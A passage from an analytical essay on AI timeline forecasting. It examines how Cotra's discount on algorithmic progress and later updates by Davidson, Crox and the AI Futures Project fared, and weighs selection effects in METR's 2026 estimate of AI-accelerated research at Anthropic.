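Cotra acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Cotra also warned in the report that there was "massive room for judgment" about the size of the adjustment, and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the opposite direction. One early reader objected that a halving time of about 2.5 years might suit ordinary incremental work but was too slow if important new ideas were also counted.

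### Davidson's version

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's method in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. He noted that in most domains where people had measured progress, algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years. For the algorithms that would train human-level AI, he followed Cotra in making the "conservative assumption" that efficiency would double every 2.5 years, or grow about 1.32-fold a year. He estimated that a faster rate would bring human-level AI forward by two to five years.

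The discount also affected Davidson's estimate of the returns to research, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research spending doubles. He fitted this number to past data and got about 1.25. A 2.5-year doubling time is continuous growth of about 28% a year, so returns of 1.25 imply that this spending was growing by about 22% a year. If he had used a 16-month doubling time with the same growth in spending, the returns would have been about 2.3.

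As Anson Ho explains for Epoch AI, the usual models predict a self-sustaining software explosion when the returns exceed 1. A discount on past progress can therefore bring the estimated returns close to that threshold. But faster measured progress doesn't necessarily mean higher returns, because research inputs may also have grown faster than Davidson assumed.

Davidson left out the discount when he argued that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI within a year. That argument relied on AI software already doubling in efficiency about once a year. A forecaster who thinks selection inflates this rate should correct it wherever it appears, or explain why the correction applies to only some arguments.

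### What the later figures implied

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with figures from Epoch AI. He reports that effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year in the original model and about 12-fold in the new data. Alexander draws on this update in Astral Codex Ten but gives totals of 3.6-fold for the old forecasts and 10.7-fold for Epoch AI's figures.

Crox and Alexander both put algorithmic progress at a factor of about 1.3 a year in the old forecasts and 3 in the new figures, so they must differ on physical compute. Dividing each total by the algorithmic factor gives the implied growth in physical compute.

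| Account | Old total | New total | Old physical compute | New physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crox | 2.5 | 12 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Alexander | 3.6 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

On a log scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about 77% of the forecast error in effective compute using Alexander's totals, but only 53% using Crox's. Alexander's conclusion that algorithmic progress was "where all the action was" is therefore much stronger than Crox's figures support.

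Alexander also attributes too much of the change in dates to the growth rates. He writes that Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's update, those numbers alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a separate assumption that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That assumption lowered the estimated compute needed for full automation with 2022 algorithms from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Together, the two changes gave a central date of late 2028 and an average of about 2030 across Crox's scenarios.

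In Crox's central scenario, the rate slowed from threefold to 2.25-fold by the early 2030s. His most conservative scenario used 1.5-fold throughout, because critics thought Epoch AI had overestimated the rate.

### How much of the miss came from the correction?

Neither Crox nor Alexander separates the error that Cotra added from the error already in the benchmark figure. A rough calculation can do this. Hernandez and Brown's halving time is equivalent to 1.68 times a year, Cotra's assumption was about 1.3, and the later estimate is 3. Because growth compounds, the comparison should use logarithms:

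share due to the discount = ln(1.68 ÷ 1.3) ÷ ln(3 ÷ 1.3) ≈ 0.26 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.31

The discount explains about 30% of the error in the algorithmic rate. The other 70% would have remained even if Cotra had used the benchmark figure unchanged. Using the individual rates in Cotra's report instead of 1.3 puts the discount's share between 23% (for a halving time of two years) and 36% (for 3.5 years).

The effect on dates is similar in size. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, and physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year. Developers would reach that level in about 21 years if algorithms improved 1.3-fold a year, about 18 years if they improved 1.68-fold, and about 13 years if they improved 3-fold. Dropping the discount would have removed between three and four years of the eight-year error, which fits Davidson's estimate of two to five.

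All of this assumes a true rate of 3, which researchers dispute. Ho's best guess is 10, while Patel and Han's small-scale experiments gave 1.57. The table shows how the assessment of Cotra's discount changes with the rate assumed.

| Rate taken as true | Error without the discount (1.68) | Error with the discount (1.3) | Share of the miss due to the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 29% too high | None | No miss |
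| 1.57 | 7% too high | 17% too low | All of it |
| 2 | 16% too low | 35% too low | 60% |
| 3 | 44% too low | 57% too low | 31% |
| 10 | 83% too low | 87% too low | 13% |

### Why a sound argument wasn't enough

Suppose the logarithm of a measured rate is too high by x, counting errors from every source, and a forecaster subtracts a discount of d. The remaining error is x − d, which is smaller than x only if

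x > d ÷ 2

Cotra's discount was about 0.26, so it improved the estimate only if the benchmark rate was at least 14% too high. That would put the true rate below about a factor of 1.48 a year, which is a halving time of more than 21 months.

Cotra's argument gives good reason to think that the choice of tasks pushed the measured rate up, but other features of the same measurement pushed it down. Hernandez and Brown's figure leaves out AlexNet's own contribution and any new capabilities. It also leaves out gains from better data, because they trained every network on the same images. Patel and Han later found that better data contributed more than better training recipes.

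Part of the apparent miss is therefore a difference in definition. Cotra described incremental progress as coming from better architectures and learning algorithms, while the estimate of 3 also includes better data. Byrnes, who counts data separately, estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved by roughly 30% a year since 2018, excluding the Transformer, which is almost exactly Cotra's rate. But a forecast of effective compute must also include gains from data, so the total could still be too low even if Cotra was right about algorithms alone.

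Later events also weakened Cotra's point about tuning. The leading companies now put most of their effort into general-purpose language models, which are much closer to the systems Cotra had in mind than image classifiers were. Developers can tune these models directly, so many of the savings don't have to carry over from narrower work.

Alexander instead argues in Astral Codex Ten that the miss occurred because matching AlexNet was an easy task, and measured progress is much faster on hard ones. Erdil and Besiroglu's results support this for targets near the limit of what the best models could do. But even at about AlexNet's accuracy, they found a halving time of less than eight months, close to the 7.6 months that a threefold yearly gain implies. Difficulty therefore can't explain most of the difference, at least in their data.

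### Discounts, intervals and better-matched evidence

A judgmental discount is problematic because nothing in the data limits its size. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho considers the same bias, that developers tune models to benchmarks and improve them less elsewhere. He concludes that it should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, though he wishes he could be more precise. Cotra and Ho agree on the direction of the bias, but Cotra's correction halved the logarithm of the rate.

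This freedom can also let a forecaster's prior view influence the result. Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recalls changing the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked whether his intuition had come first, since the same model could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

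A wider interval is safer when nobody knows the size of the bias. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised Cotra's model for giving algorithmic efficiency a single fixed value instead of a distribution that changes over time. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn from ranges, and they gave about a 10% chance of human-level AI before 2030, although the median was 2043.

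But each of Davidson's ranges had half its probability on either side of his best guess, so any bias in the guess would shift the range too. Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times a year for algorithms may be a fair summary of the evidence, but it is too wide to help much with planning. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the interval implies that a trillionfold increase in effective compute would take anywhere from 5 to 14 years.

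Forecasters can also look for evidence closer to the system in question. Hernandez and Brown's 2020 paper also reported that translation systems had become 61 times as efficient in three years, a factor of about 3.9 a year. The newer system was a Transformer, like today's language models, and in hindsight this result was a better guide than the image classifiers. But it was a single comparison over a short period, on a task included in the study because progress had been large. A forecaster who chose it in 2020 would have had trouble defending the choice against a charge of selection.

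In a more recent example, Ho notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both used about the same training compute. He cites a calculation from similar models that implies progress of two to five times a year. These are the right kind of system, but developers can tune their models to a public benchmark like MMLU, so Cotra's objection still applies.

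Forecasters can also use a separate rate for the frontier, since the date of transformative AI depends on the best models rather than on how cheaply others can copy them. It is less clear whether this rate should be higher or lower. Alexander expects faster progress at the frontier because the tasks are harder. Scher's distinction between catching up and advancing suggests slower progress there, because a small model can learn from an existing larger one.

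Checking old forecasts against outcomes would settle such questions if the outcomes were clear. But Crox and Alexander compared Cotra's assumption with a later estimate, which may also be wrong. Forecasting tournaments can use questions with definite answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, had forecasters predict how much training efficiency on ImageNet would improve by 2024 and by 2030. Such forecasts are easier to score, but they rely on the kind of narrow benchmark that Cotra distrusted. People are also more likely to write retrospectives about famous forecasts that missed, so a discount that worked may get little attention.

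### How forecasters work now

The AI Futures Project still uses effective compute, but no longer estimates from biology how much is needed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places Cotra's method in a tradition that began with Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who compared computers with the brain's operations per second. The project's model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

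In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

By August the forecasters were looking for alternatives to time horizons, because nobody knew what length of task would correspond to an Automated Coder and people disagreed about whether the trend would speed up as effective compute grew. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the requirement for an Automated Coder. One used company revenue, and the other used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The forecasters preferred the uplift method, which extrapolates the doubling time of (uplift − 1). For example, if uplift is 1.5 and the part above 1 doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2 after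 six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months.

A larger change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

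They then forecast when companies would have a Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in labour productivity | Mid-2028 |
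| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they name METR's assessment as the biggest influence. These methods mostly do not rely on the historical rate of algorithmic progress, but the rate still matters for understanding what a doubled pace means.

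Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute used to grow 10.7-fold a year. Doubling the pace of capability gains then means squaring this factor, to about 114. If physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, algorithms and data have to improve about 32-fold a year instead of 3-fold. If they used to improve only 1.57-fold a year, the same doubling would require about 9-fold. An error in the historical rate would therefore greatly change the efficiency gain inferred from a measured acceleration.

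### What selection effects does the new evidence have?

METR's acceleration estimate is based only on Anthropic's models and uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

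A forecaster predicting when the first developer will reach a milestone can reasonably use a single company as the sample, if that company is likely to get there first. But one company is a poor sample of the industry, and a company that has just pulled ahead may also have had an unusually good run.

The tasks are selected too. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. Cotra raised a similar objection in 2020. METR limits its claim to the tasks it measured and does not lower the number by a guessed amount. Forecasters who predict the automation of all research have to extend the estimate to other tasks themselves.

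According to Lorica, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. An analyst who places a break at the date where a noisy trend appears to bend upwards will also tend to overestimate the slope after it.

The public also sees only part of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Techniques that speed up research are especially likely to be redacted for that reason, so the published evidence may look weaker than the full record. But METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and says much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't tell whether seeing the redacted material would raise or lower their estimates.

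Staff reports are a weaker source. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's employee survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the framing was a problem, and METR's own research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Lifland and colleagues likewise warn that the self-reported productivity gains in their November forecasts may be too optimistic.

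Cotra now also thinks that progress has accelerated sharply. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's assessment to conclude that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) claims only that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

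Finally, the filtered model in Lifland and colleagues' forecast selects on a noisy result. It keeps only the runs in which AI speeds up progress about 1.7-fold, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance to a true speed-up of 1.7 and a 96% chance to 1.2, and METR's result was five times as likely if the speed-up was 1.7. The chance of 1.7 would rise to about 17%, but the filter sets it to 100%. The original 4% may have been far too low, as the forecasters suspect, but then the model's other assumptions need checking before anyone relies on the remaining runs.
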